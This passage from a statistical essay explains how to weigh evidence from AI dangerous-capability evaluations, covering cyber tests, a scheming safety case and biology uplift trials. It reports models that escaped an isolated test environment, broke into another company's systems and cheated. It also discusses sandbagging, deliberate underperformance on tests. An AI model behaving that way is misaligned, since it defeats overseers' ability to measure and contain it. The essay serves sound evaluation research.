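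When the rival hypothesis is a low success rate instead of zero, extra failures can even weaken the evidence for it. Suppose the model's rate is either 1% or 10%, and it has a 10% chance of failing every attempt whatever its rate. The ratio in favour of 1% peaks at 6.2 to 1 after 44 failures and falls to 1.4 to 1 after 300. Three hundred failures in a row would be surprising even at 1%, so the best explanation is that something went wrong with the test.

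### How large the chance of a miss might be

Evaluators seldom publish anything a reader could use to work out s. SecureBio's essay *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* says that scores are usually lower bounds, because a motivated user with time and resources can probably get more out of a model than a standard test does. It describes test recognition and sandbagging as a growing source of uncertainty that nobody has conclusively resolved. A developer could also deliberately lower its own model's score. SecureBio still thinks that a poor result from a properly elicited model should make people more confident that the model is safe, but warns that such results are "only as good as the elicitation behind them".

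A measured rate of test recognition would not equal s, because a model can recognise a test and still try hard. Suppose, for illustration, that a model recognises the test in 40% of evaluations and deliberately fails throughout a quarter of those. Sandbagging then contributes 10 percentage points to s, and failed elicitation may add more. If the model recognises the test on only some attempts, the effect is closer to a lower success rate than to a fixed limit.

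Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, build the chance of a miss into a mathematical model of testing. They rank capabilities by how dangerous they are and give each level u a sensitivity r(u), the rate at which the tests detect it. If an AI system's true level is y, the probability that the tests reveal nothing above some lower level x is

exp(−∫ₓʸ r(u) du).

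A total sensitivity of 3 between the two levels leaves a 5% chance of a miss, while a total of 0.5 leaves a 61% chance. A gap in the tests just below a system's true level therefore leads evaluators to underestimate that level. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that accurate figures will usually be hard to get, although evaluators may be able to judge which levels they test better.

### When a success is false

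The chance of a false success limits how strongly a success can support a claim of capability. Suppose a model without the capability would produce the observed result with probability f, through leaked answers in its training data, cheating or a scoring error. A model with the capability would produce that result with probability at most 1, so the likelihood ratio is at most 1/f. Kaur gives this limit for a harmful answer that evaluators have reproduced. For example, if a model without the capability had a 2% chance of succeeding by cheating, a success would favour the capability by at most 50 to 1.

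Random scoring errors matter most when successes are few. If the scorer wrongly records a success on 1% of failed attempts, a model that cannot do the task will show exactly one success in 30 attempts about 22% of the time, compared with 12% for a model whose true success rate is 10%. One recorded success therefore favours the hypothesis that the model cannot do the task over the 10% rate by about 2 to 1. Three recorded successes favour the 10% rate by about 75 to 1, because three separate errors are improbable. But if the model has seen the answers, 30 successes may be no better evidence of capability than three.

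Evaluators can often reduce f after the test by reading the record of a successful attempt to see how the model did it, and then repeating the test with a new problem. A failure is harder to check, since a deliberate mistake may look like a genuine one. SecureBio recommends guarding against leaks by keeping some questions private and adding "canary strings", unique pieces of text that help reveal whether a test has entered training data.

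OpenAI disclosed a serious case of cheating in July 2026. According to CSIS, models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated test environment, compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat. Successes that relied on this information are poor evidence that the models could do the set tasks. But the break-in was evidence of a different and arguably more worrying capability. The probability f therefore depends on the claim. A model that could not solve the set tasks might easily score well by stealing the answers, but a model that could not break into real systems would have been very unlikely to break into Hugging Face's.

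### A perfect pass rate that leaves a question open

OpenAI said that its then unreleased Astra model had no part in that incident. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts on the Zero Energy network, and nobody has suggested that those successes were false. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes a setup mistake that gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. Although the models had no login credentials, AISI acknowledged that they effectively started from "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold in the network.

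The result is strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can take over this network from such a foothold. It is much weaker evidence that the model could have broken in from outside. A model that could operate only from inside would also have succeeded in all 12 attempts, so the likelihood ratio between that hypothesis and "can also break in from outside" is close to 1. Another hundred successes with the same setup would not change that ratio. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version, which is the right remedy.

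The test conditions limit other claims in the same way. No security team was watching the network or responding to the attack, and AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. The results therefore can't show whether the models would evade defenders, or what the public version would agree to do. AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's Critical rating, but an attack that begins with a foothold counts as "end-to-end" only on some readings of OpenAI's definition.

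The extra access did not make the task trivial, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy. But AISI noted that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, so its failures are only limited evidence of what it could not do. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded on Zero Energy, solved none of the "Elite" challenges in FrontierCyber, a set of tests on real software and hardware. Astra's two results are compatible because the tasks differ, and no one could have predicted either result from the other.

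### Testing the test on a capable model

Kaur's remedy for an unknown chance of a miss is a positive control, a reference model that evaluators already know to have the capability. They run the same procedure on it and count how often they get a success. This estimates q₁, the probability that the procedure elicits the harmful behaviour if the worrying hypothesis is true. They also need q₀, the same probability if the reassuring hypothesis is true. After n independent failures of the whole procedure, the likelihood ratio is

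[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

In red-teaming, people often judge a procedure by its attack success rate, which corresponds to q₁ alone. Kaur's invented figures show why this is no measure of evidence:

| Elicitation rate if the model is dangerous (q₁) | Elicitation rate if it is acceptable (q₀) | Failures of the procedure | Ratio for the reassuring hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 9 to 1 |
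| 90% | 85% | 5 | 7.6 to 1 |
| 90% | 90% | any number | 1 to 1 |

All three procedures have the same success rate against dangerous models. The last one succeeds just as often against acceptable models, so its failure is no evidence of which kind of model was tested. The first distinguishes the two kinds so well that one failure is as strong evidence as about 4,400 harmless answers to prompts from a fixed list, when the rates of harmful answers under the two hypotheses are 0.1% and 0.05%.

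This comparison holds only if evaluators count attempts correctly. An expert who sends a model 100 messages, choosing each based on the previous answer, has made one attempt, not 100. An independent repetition needs a fresh start with a different expert or random seed. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the method in their own favour by miscounting attempts.

Laboratories routinely build reference models, according to Kaur, but almost none report the resulting elicitation rate. To measure it well enough to show with 95% confidence that a 30-attempt evaluation misses a capable model less than 10% of the time, evaluators would need to repeat the whole evaluation 29 times on capable models without a miss. Even this would show only that the limit on a null result was at least 10 to 1.

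A control also has to resemble the model under test. If the new model underperforms when it suspects a test and the reference model does not, the control will make the procedure look more sensitive than it is. Kaur calls this the sharpest form of the sandbagging concern, and adds that a single strategy of underperforming would limit how much any combination of tests could reveal. Controls are better at exposing broken tools and poor prompts than at detecting sandbagging. GPT-6.2 Astra can now serve as a control for Zero Energy because its result shows that the task is possible, so an impossible task can't explain a later model's failure from the same starting point. If AISI removes the accidental access, it will need a new control.

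The reassuring rate q₀ is harder to measure because evaluators must find models they know to be acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper limit when no estimate is available, which may understate the strength of the null result.

### Attempts that succeed or fail together

Even when nothing has gone wrong, attempts at the same task often succeed or fail together, as they did on GAIA. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect. If evaluators make m attempts at each task, and the correlation between attempts at the same task is ρ, the variance of the pass rate is

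1 + (m − 1)ρ

times what it would be for independent attempts. Dividing the number of attempts by this factor gives the effective sample size. At ρ = 0 every attempt counts in full, and at ρ = 1 all the attempts at one task count as a single attempt.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the correlation between runs on the same problem for 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, with five runs per problem for each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. The median correlation was 0.744, which gives a design effect of about 4. With one prompt, a model's 495 runs therefore give roughly as much information about new problems as 124 independent runs. An interval that treated all 495 as independent was about half as wide as it should have been. With correct intervals, the data could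 not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of models adjacent in the ranking.

For the 99 tested problems, the same interval was about twice as wide as necessary. To see why, suppose a model always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half. Its pass rate on this set will be exactly 50% every time, so there is no uncertainty about how it performs on these problems. But another set might contain more or fewer problems that it can solve. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) treats performance on the tested problems and performance on tasks in general as separate quantities to estimate. The first is appropriate for comparing two models on a published benchmark, and the second for a claim about tasks in general. Most claims about danger are of the second kind, since attackers will not restrict themselves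 to the evaluators' tasks.

The difference can be large for a null result. Suppose the 30 failures in our example came from five attempts at each of six tasks, with the correlation that Zhou and colleagues measured and success rates that follow a beta distribution across tasks. A model with an average success rate of 10% would fail all 30 attempts about 37% of the time, not 4.2%. The ratio in favour of "cannot do it" would fall from 24:1 to less than 3:1. The correlation for hacking tasks may be quite different, but evaluators can estimate it from repeated runs. They can't estimate it from Zero Energy, which is a single network, so its 12 successful runs could be worth little more than one as evidence about hardened networks in general.

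A model's scores on old and new problems can also differ for reasons other than chance. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze, reports a score of 39% on a version rebuilt with software vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The old problems may have leaked into the training data, or the new ones may be harder. Either way, an interval calculated from the first score would have misled readers about the second.

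Ye also considers the share of problems that a model can ever solve, which corresponds to the existence claim. Repeated runs can put only a lower bound on this share. If the successes were genuine, Irregular's figure of 20 out of 22 challenges means that GPT-6 Astra can sometimes solve at least 91% of them, and possibly all.

Reports sometimes omit the counts that such calculations need. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced an answer worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five answers per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but did not say how many of them were harmful. A reader can put an interval on the share of prompts that produced a harmful answer, but cannot calculate the share of answers that were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience.

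### Reviewers who declined to give numbers

External reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case used likelihoods to weigh the evidence but chose not to put numbers on them. The safety case concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming because it would need both situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances) and stealth on the level of the most skilled humans, and its poor test results indicated that it lacked at least one of these.

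Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, asked whether each piece of evidence would be more expected if the claim were true than if it were false. This is the comparison behind Good's measure of confirmation, and Bloomfield had helped to develop the framework that the team applied. The reviewers nevertheless left numerical estimates out of their main text, for three reasons:

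- The likelihoods were highly subjective.
- The pieces of evidence overlapped, so the reviewers could not treat them as independent.
- The main disagreements were about whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results would carry over to real use, not about how to combine the evidence precisely.

The reviewers instead used verbal grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. The stealth results gave "moderate" confirmation that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not robustly show top human-level stealth on the tasks Google DeepMind had designed, but only "weak" confirmation that it lacked such stealth in deployment. For situational awareness, the grades were likewise moderate for the specific behaviours the tests measured and weak for the ability itself. The reviewers also objected that Google DeepMind had not proved that the model was not sandbagging, and that its stealth tests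 were less independent than their number suggested.

The limit of 1/s explains the drop from moderate to weak. Suppose the test results favour inability on the tested tasks by 10 to 1, but a model with enough stealth to be dangerous in deployment would still fail those tasks a third of the time. The same results can then favour inability in deployment by at most 3 to 1. These figures are invented, but anyone interpreting the verbal grades has to assume something like them.

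A higher ratio would not have been enough to support the overall argument, because the reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires stealth. They cited the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million computers although nobody had hidden anything. The team members who weighed the evidence found the exercise useful for examining the evidence from different angles, but they did not find the resulting grades useful.

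### Are likelihoods less subjective than priors?

If evaluators have to guess s and f, the likelihood ratio loses some of the objectivity that made it attractive. Disagreement about s is in one respect worse than disagreement about priors, because more data may never settle it. Suppose a developer puts s at 1% and a critic puts it at 50%, and both start with a 50% probability that the model's success rate is 10% and a 50% probability that it is zero. After 100 failures, the developer gives the 10% rate a probability of 1% and the critic gives it 33%, and further failures will not narrow the gap.

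Frequentists who decline to estimate s still assume a value for it. An ordinary p-value of 0.042 for 30 failures is calculated with s set to zero, a stronger assumption than most critics would accept.

The likelihood that a procedure misses a capable model depends partly on the procedure, so evaluators can measure it with positive controls and may be able to reuse the figure for similar models. No comparable experiment measures the prior probability that a new model is dangerous. Where controls are possible, s is therefore less subjective than a prior, but it may be no less subjective for sandbagging by a model more capable than any available control.

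Evaluators can also separate the disputed part of the likelihood from the accepted part. Everyone who accepts the binomial model can agree that 30 failures favour "cannot do it" over a 10% success rate by at least 5 to 1 if s is below 16%, and by less than 2 to 1 if s is above 48%. Readers can then decide which value of s is plausible. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues were right that a single number would have suggested too much precision, but the labels "moderate" and "weak" depend on the same subjective likelihoods, and ranges with stated assumptions would have been easier to challenge.

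## Two biology trials read by each school

A model can also be dangerous because of what it helps people do. Researchers measure this with uplift trials, in which some participants have access to AI and others do not. Such a trial has two unknown success rates, one with AI and one without, and disputes about uplift are about how the two compare.

### OpenAI's 2024 study and its critics

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early trial with 50 biology experts with PhDs and 50 students. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet. Everyone attempted five written research tasks covering the stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. Graders scored the answers without knowing which came from GPT-4 users. Access to GPT-4 raised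 the average accuracy score, out of ten, by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. The experts used a special version that answered dangerous questions without refusing, so the difference in models may explain part of the gap between the two gains.

OpenAI reported that neither gain was statistically significant. It had tested each task separately for each group on five measures, including accuracy, completeness and time taken, and had applied the Bonferroni correction. If all 50 comparisons counted, the correction would have lowered the p-value threshold for significance from 5% to 0.1%. According to a footnote, the difference in accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested only total accuracy.

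Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the footnote gave the right analysis and the main text the wrong one. Researchers use the correction to guard against trying many comparisons and reporting whichever one looks interesting. This study had one obvious question, whether a language model makes people more accurate, and Marcus thought a single test should have answered it. He thought OpenAI had underreported a real effect, the opposite mistake to p-hacking.

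Marcus seems right about the main result. OpenAI wanted the study to be a "tripwire" for dangerous models, and acknowledged that in such work a false negative could be much worse than a false positive. The Bonferroni correction makes false negatives more common.

But the correction has some merit, as Marcus's own essay shows. He notes that 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 succeeded at one task, formulation, compared with 1 of the 25 without it. That is a fourfold difference, but chance alone would produce one at least as large in the same direction about 17% of the time. He also picked it from ten combinations of task and group, which is the kind of selection the correction guards against. Marcus argues too that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which he considers as unlikely as five coins all landing tails (1 in 32). However, the same 25 people did all five tasks, so one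 unusually able group could account for all five results.

A likelihoodist would skip the argument about significance. A one-sided p-value of 5% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 4 to 1 for the best-fitting gain over no gain, regardless of how many other tests OpenAI ran. The footnote gives no p-value, so readers can infer only that the ratio was about 4 to 1 or more. Even a ratio of 4 to 1 would be modest evidence that GPT-4 helped, and would not be evidence that it was harmless.

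Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, noted that the same differences in score could have been significant with many more participants. He also criticised the scoring, which gave participants who missed an early step no credit for later ones. Someone who got everything else right could therefore score about the same as someone who knew nothing. The study tested only whether people could find information, not whether they could use it in a laboratory.

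### The Active Site trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the laboratory work itself. The non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete five tasks. Together the tasks modelled the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. One group of 76 had only the internet, while the other 77 participants could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters off. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to work out which materials and equipment they needed. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

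The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues had registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus.

| Task | Successes with AI (77 people) | Successes without AI (76 people) | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 63 | 59 | 1.05 |
| Cell culture (core) | 53 | 42 | 1.25 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 12 | 14 | 0.85 |
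| Virus production (core) | 14 | 9 | 1.54 |
| RNA quantification | 8 | 5 | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 4 | 5 | 0.79 |

Hong and colleagues used Fisher's exact test on the main outcome and got a p-value of 0.759. This means that if AI made no difference, and the total of nine completions is taken as fixed, the AI group would have four or more of them about 76% of the time. The p-value is high because the AI group did slightly worse, and the test was one-sided, so only a better result for the AI group could have given a low p-value.

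A frequentist can also ask how severely the trial tested particular claims. If AI had tripled the odds of completing the workflow, the AI group would have had more than four of the nine completions 95% of the time. The claim that AI less than tripled the odds therefore has a severity of 0.95. The severity is 0.89 for the claim that AI multiplied the odds by less than 2.25, and only 0.51 for the claim that AI did not raise them at all. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large gain, but it provides almost no evidence that AI failed to raise the odds.

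Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants to give the test a power of 90%, assuming that 18.8% would complete the workflow without AI and 40.4% with it. Only about 6% of participants completed it, which lowered the power. The team calculated afterwards that it was about 36% for detecting a doubling of the odds of completion and 73% for a tripling. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible both with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters and with AI more than doubling it.

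### Why the Bayesian estimate points the other way

After finding so few completions, Hong and colleagues fitted Bayesian models to the results of all five tasks. The model they chose is hierarchical, like HiBayES, and also allows participants to differ in skill. It estimates that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive.

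This estimate uses much more data than Fisher's test. There were only nine completions of the whole workflow, but 279 successes at individual tasks, 150 of them in the AI group. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, so the average effect is positive.

The different outcomes are only part of the explanation, because the model also estimates the effect on the core workflow. It estimates a 1.32-fold gain, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35 and a 77.8% probability of a positive effect, although only 4 people completed the workflow with AI, against 5 without it. This estimate comes largely from results on the separate tasks, and it implies that the lower count with AI was mostly bad luck. That is reasonable if AI helps people who are close to finishing the workflow as much as it helps everyone else. If AI mainly helps weaker participants who then fail at a later task, the model could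 overestimate the gain in completions. Nine completions are too few to check this.

Active Site says few participants finished all three core tasks because the chance of doing so is the product of the chances for each task. If the tasks were independent, about 1.5 people with AI and 0.9 without it would have finished all three, but 4 with AI and 5 without it did. People who succeeded at one task were evidently more likely to succeed at others, partly because they had to grow cells before they could try to produce a virus. Some were probably also better at laboratory work.

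Hong and colleagues' checks support this. They compared four models by how well each predicted results that were not used to fit it. On this measure, where higher is better, the two models that accounted for individual skill scored −309 and −311, and the two that did not scored −363 and −365. Pooling information across tasks made little difference to the scores. All four models gave broadly similar estimates of the average effect but different estimates for individual tasks.

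These checks varied the structure of the model, not its priors. The paper describes the priors only as "weakly informative", meant to keep the estimates within a reasonable range, and gives their values only in the published code. With 279 successes, mild priors probably have little influence on the average effect. They could matter more for the prediction about a new task, which depends on how much the effect of AI varies between tasks. Five tasks are too few to estimate that variation well, so the prior on it may affect the width of the interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

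The p-value of 0.759 and the probability of 85.5% also measure different things. The p-value is how often chance would give the AI group at least four of the nine completions, while 85.5% is the probability that AI helps, given the results from all the tasks and a prior. If the priors treated benefit and harm as equally probable, the posterior odds of 85.5 to 14.5 mean the data favoured a benefit by about 6 to 1, which is less than the ratio of 8 that Royall called fairly strong evidence.

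Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps and found that 21 of them were reached by more people in the AI group. This is weaker evidence than it looks, as with Marcus's five coins, because the steps involve the same people and nobody can reach a late step without passing the earlier ones. A Bayesian model of how far each participant got uses these data better. It gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

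Readers can easily mix up the two analyses. Active Site's public summary reports no significant difference in completing the workflow, then gives a best estimate of between 0.69 and 2.4 times. That range is the Bayesian interval, which also uses results from the individual tasks. The frequentist interval for the same outcome starts at 0.24, so a reader who took the range as part of the significance test would think that test much more precise than it was.

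### A likelihood ratio with an unknown baseline

Hong and colleagues do not report a likelihood ratio for the main outcome, but readers can calculate one after choosing two hypotheses to compare. Forecasts made before the results came out are a natural source. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what the trial would find. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecasts for completing the core tasks were 12% without AI and 27% with it, a 2.25-fold gain. This gain can serve as the worrying hypothesis and no gain as the reassuring one.

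Suppose that the baseline, the success rate without AI, really is 12%. Both hypotheses then make the same prediction about the internet group, so its results cancel out of the ratio. Each person in the AI group has a 27% chance of success if there is a gain and a 12% chance if there is not. With 4 successes and 73 failures, the likelihood ratio is

(0.27/0.12)⁴ × (0.73/0.88)⁷³ = 25.6 × 0.0000012 = 0.00003,

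which is about 33,000 to 1 in favour of no gain. If the baseline is 6% instead, the same gain would raise it to 13.5%, and the ratio is

(0.135/0.06)⁴ × (0.865/0.94)⁷³ = 25.6 × 0.0023 = 0.059,

or about 17 to 1 in favour of no gain.

| Success rate without AI | Rate after a 2.25-fold gain | Ratio from 4 successes in 77 |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 27% | 33,000 to 1 for no gain |
| 9% | 20% | 600 to 1 for no gain |
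| 6% | 13.5% | 17 to 1 for no gain |
| 3% | 6.75% | 1.4 to 1 for the gain |

The four successes favour the gain by a factor of 25.6 whatever the baseline, because each is 2.25 times as probable if there is a gain. The weight of the 73 failures depends on the baseline. Each failure multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.83 at a baseline of 12%, but by 0.96 at 3%, because nearly everyone would then fail with or without the gain. At 3%, the 73 failures together are too weak to outweigh the four successes.

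The 33,000 to 1 ratio compares two hypotheses that both fit the data poorly, one much worse than the other. A 12% success rate for everyone predicts about 18 completions among the 153 participants, twice the actual number. A 27% rate in the AI group predicts about 21 in that group alone. The result mostly shows that the forecasters overestimated how many novices would succeed, but the calculation counts this error as evidence against AI uplift.

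The internet group was there to measure the baseline, but five successes in 76 leave it uncertain, with a 95% Wilson interval from 2.8% to 14.5%. They favour a baseline of 6% over either 3% or 12% by about 3.4 to 1. To take this uncertainty into account, an analyst needs a rule for handling the baseline, and there are several:

- Give each hypothesis the baseline that fits both groups best. That is 5.9% if there is no gain and 3.6% if there is a 2.25-fold gain. The data then favour no gain by 3.4 to 1.
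- Take the total of nine completions as given, as Fisher's test does, and look only at how they divide between the groups. For a 2.25-fold gain in the odds of success, which is nearly the same thing when success is rare, the ratio is about 3 to 1 for no gain.
- Average over the possible baselines, as a Bayesian would. With equal weight on every baseline up to 40%, the ratio is 5.6 to 1 for no gain.

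All three ratios are modest, and they agree much better with the wide confidence interval than 33,000 to 1 does.

An analyst would have to be practically certain of the forecast 12% baseline to report a ratio close to 33,000 to 1. Suppose the analyst is 90% sure that the baseline is 12% and gives the other 10% to a baseline of 6%. Averaging over the two baselines, and using the results of both groups, gives a ratio of only about 23 to 1 in favor of no gain. The data are so improbable with a 12% baseline and a gain that nearly all the remaining support for a gain comes from the 6% baseline.

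The claim "AI raises novices' success 2.25-fold" leaves the baseline success rate open, so it covers many pairs of success rates even though it looks like a point hypothesis. Choosing a baseline is the same problem as choosing a weighting within a hypothesis, except that nobody set out to argue about the baseline. Anyone who reports a likelihood ratio for this claim should show how it changes across the plausible baselines.

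### How the forecasters responded

The companion survey also recorded forecasters' priors before the trial and their views again afterwards, which is rarely done. The median superforecaster expected success rates of 8% without AI and 16% with it, while the median virologist expected 30% and 40%. The virologists knew the most about laboratory work but made the least accurate forecasts, although Parry and colleagues caution against drawing firm conclusions from such small groups. A regulator who used the virologists' forecasts as a prior would have expected about 31 completions in the AI group, but there were four.

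Parry and colleagues also asked how likely it was that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. For a single forecaster, that change would imply a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5 to 1 against an outbreak.

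That is a sensible size for the update, since an outbreak depends on many things besides novices' laboratory skills, such as whether anyone wants to cause one. Part of the shift may not be due to the trial, because the respondents had also seen one another's forecasts by then. In the first survey, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Evidence that shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5 can do little to settle disagreements that large, so seeing the other forecasts probably helped narrow the range in the second survey.

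In the survey, forecasters also said how they would respond to a more worrying result. If a future trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without it, their median forecast for an outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. Answers like this are useful because people commit to how much a result would count before they know whether they will like it.

### A larger gain on computer-based tasks

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect. They gave 57 novices difficult computer-based biology problems from eight sets of tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Scores from experts without AI were available for four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three of them.

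The figure of 4.16 needs care because Zhang and colleagues label its interval an odds ratio, and the rise in accuracy they report, from about 5% to just over 17%, is closer to 3.5-fold. The design was also weaker than Active Site's. Ten people did all the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between working with and without AI, and a few participants found some of the questions online. Still, these flaws can't easily explain a gain of this size on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a virology design task for which all participants received the key scientific paper, so those without AI no longer had to find it.

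The two studies are compatible. Both used models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, but one measured correct answers and the other measured laboratory work with living cells, DNA and viruses. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares them, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. The 4.16-fold gain would therefore have been a badly misleading prior for the laboratory trial.

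One explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing laboratory work and can't easily get from text. Participants in both of Active Site's groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The novices may also have used AI poorly. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and in the computer-based study the models working alone often did better than the novices they were helping. METR, which evaluates AI models, published an essay by one of the trial's co-authors arguing that a trial like this measures a combination of what the model can do and how well people use it, so it may underestimate what more skilled users could achieve.

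A third explanation is that the advice was wrong. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, analysed the participants' chat transcripts and found that the models had often given incorrect advice, for example about which pieces of DNA to use. They also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. This explanation fits the table of results, because the only task on which the AI group did worse was molecular cloning, which depends on choosing the right DNA.

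These explanations predict different results for a trial with newer models. The gain from AI should be larger if wrong advice was the main obstacle, but better advice should change little if the main obstacle was tacit knowledge. Active Site intends to repeat the trial, but no results appear to have been published. The forecasters expected only a small change. Their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. If they are right about 2026, another trial with about 150 people would have very little chance of distinguishing that 7% from the 6.6% of novices who succeeded without AI.

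## How much evidence a decision needs, and who must supply it

Someone has to decide whether to release the model even when a trial is too small to tell two success rates apart. How strong the evidence must be depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Let L be the harm from releasing a dangerous model divided by the harm from unnecessarily delaying an acceptable one. If L is 100, one dangerous release does as much harm as 100 unnecessary delays.

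After a test result E, the expected cost of releasing the model is P(H₁ | E) × L, counted in unneeded delays, and the expected cost of waiting is P(H₀ | E). Releasing is the better choice if the first is no larger than the second, which means that the posterior odds are 1/L or less. Since the posterior odds are the likelihood ratio times the prior odds, Kaur arrives at this rule:

release if the likelihood ratio ≤ 1/(L × prior odds).

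If L is 100 and the prior odds between a 10% and a 1% success rate are even, the ratio has to fall to 0.01, or 100 to 1 in favour of the lower rate. Thirty failures give only 17 to 1. The probability that the model is dangerous is then 5.4%, so releasing it has an expected loss of 5.4 delays, against 0.95 for waiting. Each further failure strengthens the evidence by a factor of 1.1, so the developer needs 49 failures in total, which give 107 to 1.

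| Prior for the 10% rate | Straight failures needed if L is 10 | If L is 100 | If L is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 1 | 25 |
| 10% | 2 | 26 | 50 |
| 50% | 25 | 49 | 73 |
| 90% | 48 | 72 | 96 |

Making L or the prior odds ten times larger adds only about 24 failures to the requirement. This is encouraging, because nobody knows L to within a factor of ten. But the requirement is much larger when the harm is rare. Kaur compares a rate of harmful answers with half that rate. With an L of 100 and even prior odds, the comparison requires 915 clean prompts if the higher rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

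The table also assumes that the failures are genuine. If a capable model has even a 1% chance of failing every attempt, the ratio never reaches 100 to 1. With an L of 100 and even prior odds, no number of failures would then justify a release.

L also depends on the alternative to release. A month of extra monitoring burdens a developer less than a cancelled launch does, so L is higher for a decision to skip the monitoring. A developer therefore needs stronger evidence of safety to skip an easy precaution than to skip a burdensome one.

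### The costs hidden in an error rate

Frequentists leave out the prior odds and limit how often the rule may clear a dangerous model. If a dangerous model succeeds on 10% of attempts, a 1% limit means requiring 44 straight failures before clearing a model. Requiring 49, as in the Bayesian calculation, would clear such a model about 0.6% of the time.

With two point hypotheses, both schools release the model if the likelihood ratio is below some cut-off. They choose the cut-off differently, so we can take a frequentist rule and calculate what losses would justify it. For a Bayesian, clearing a model after no successes in 30 attempts, but not after one, makes sense only if L times the prior odds is between 1.6 and 17. A regulator who follows this rule and thinks the two rates equally probable is therefore acting as though a dangerous release were at most 17 times as bad as a needless delay.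 That may be about right for a tool that writes phishing emails, but it looks far too low for help with a biological weapon.

The frequentist calculation shows how the whole plan would perform, which the Bayesian threshold leaves out. Forty-nine failures in a row are enough to justify a release, but 49 attempts with no successes tolerated is a poor test to plan. It would clear only 61% of models with a 1% success rate. With an L of 100 and even odds, its expected loss is 0.48 delays per model, hardly better than the 0.50 from never releasing anything. A plan of 100 attempts that tolerates two successes clears 92% of models at 1% and 0.2% of those at 10%, and its expected loss is 0.14.

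### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

A significance test gives the benefit of the doubt to whichever hypothesis it presumes true. If the data are weak, the test rejects nothing and the presumption decides the outcome. Ten attempts at the hazardous task show how much this can matter, using the 5% level throughout:

| Successes in 10 attempts | If the test presumes "10% or more" | If the test presumes "1% or less" | Likelihood ratio |
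|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hold back (p-value 0.35) | Release (p-value 1) | 2.6 to 1 for the 1% rate |
| 1 | Hold back (p-value 0.74) | Release (p-value 0.096) | 4.2 to 1 for the 10% rate |
| 2 | Hold back (p-value 0.93) | Hold back (p-value 0.004) | 47 to 1 for the 10% rate |

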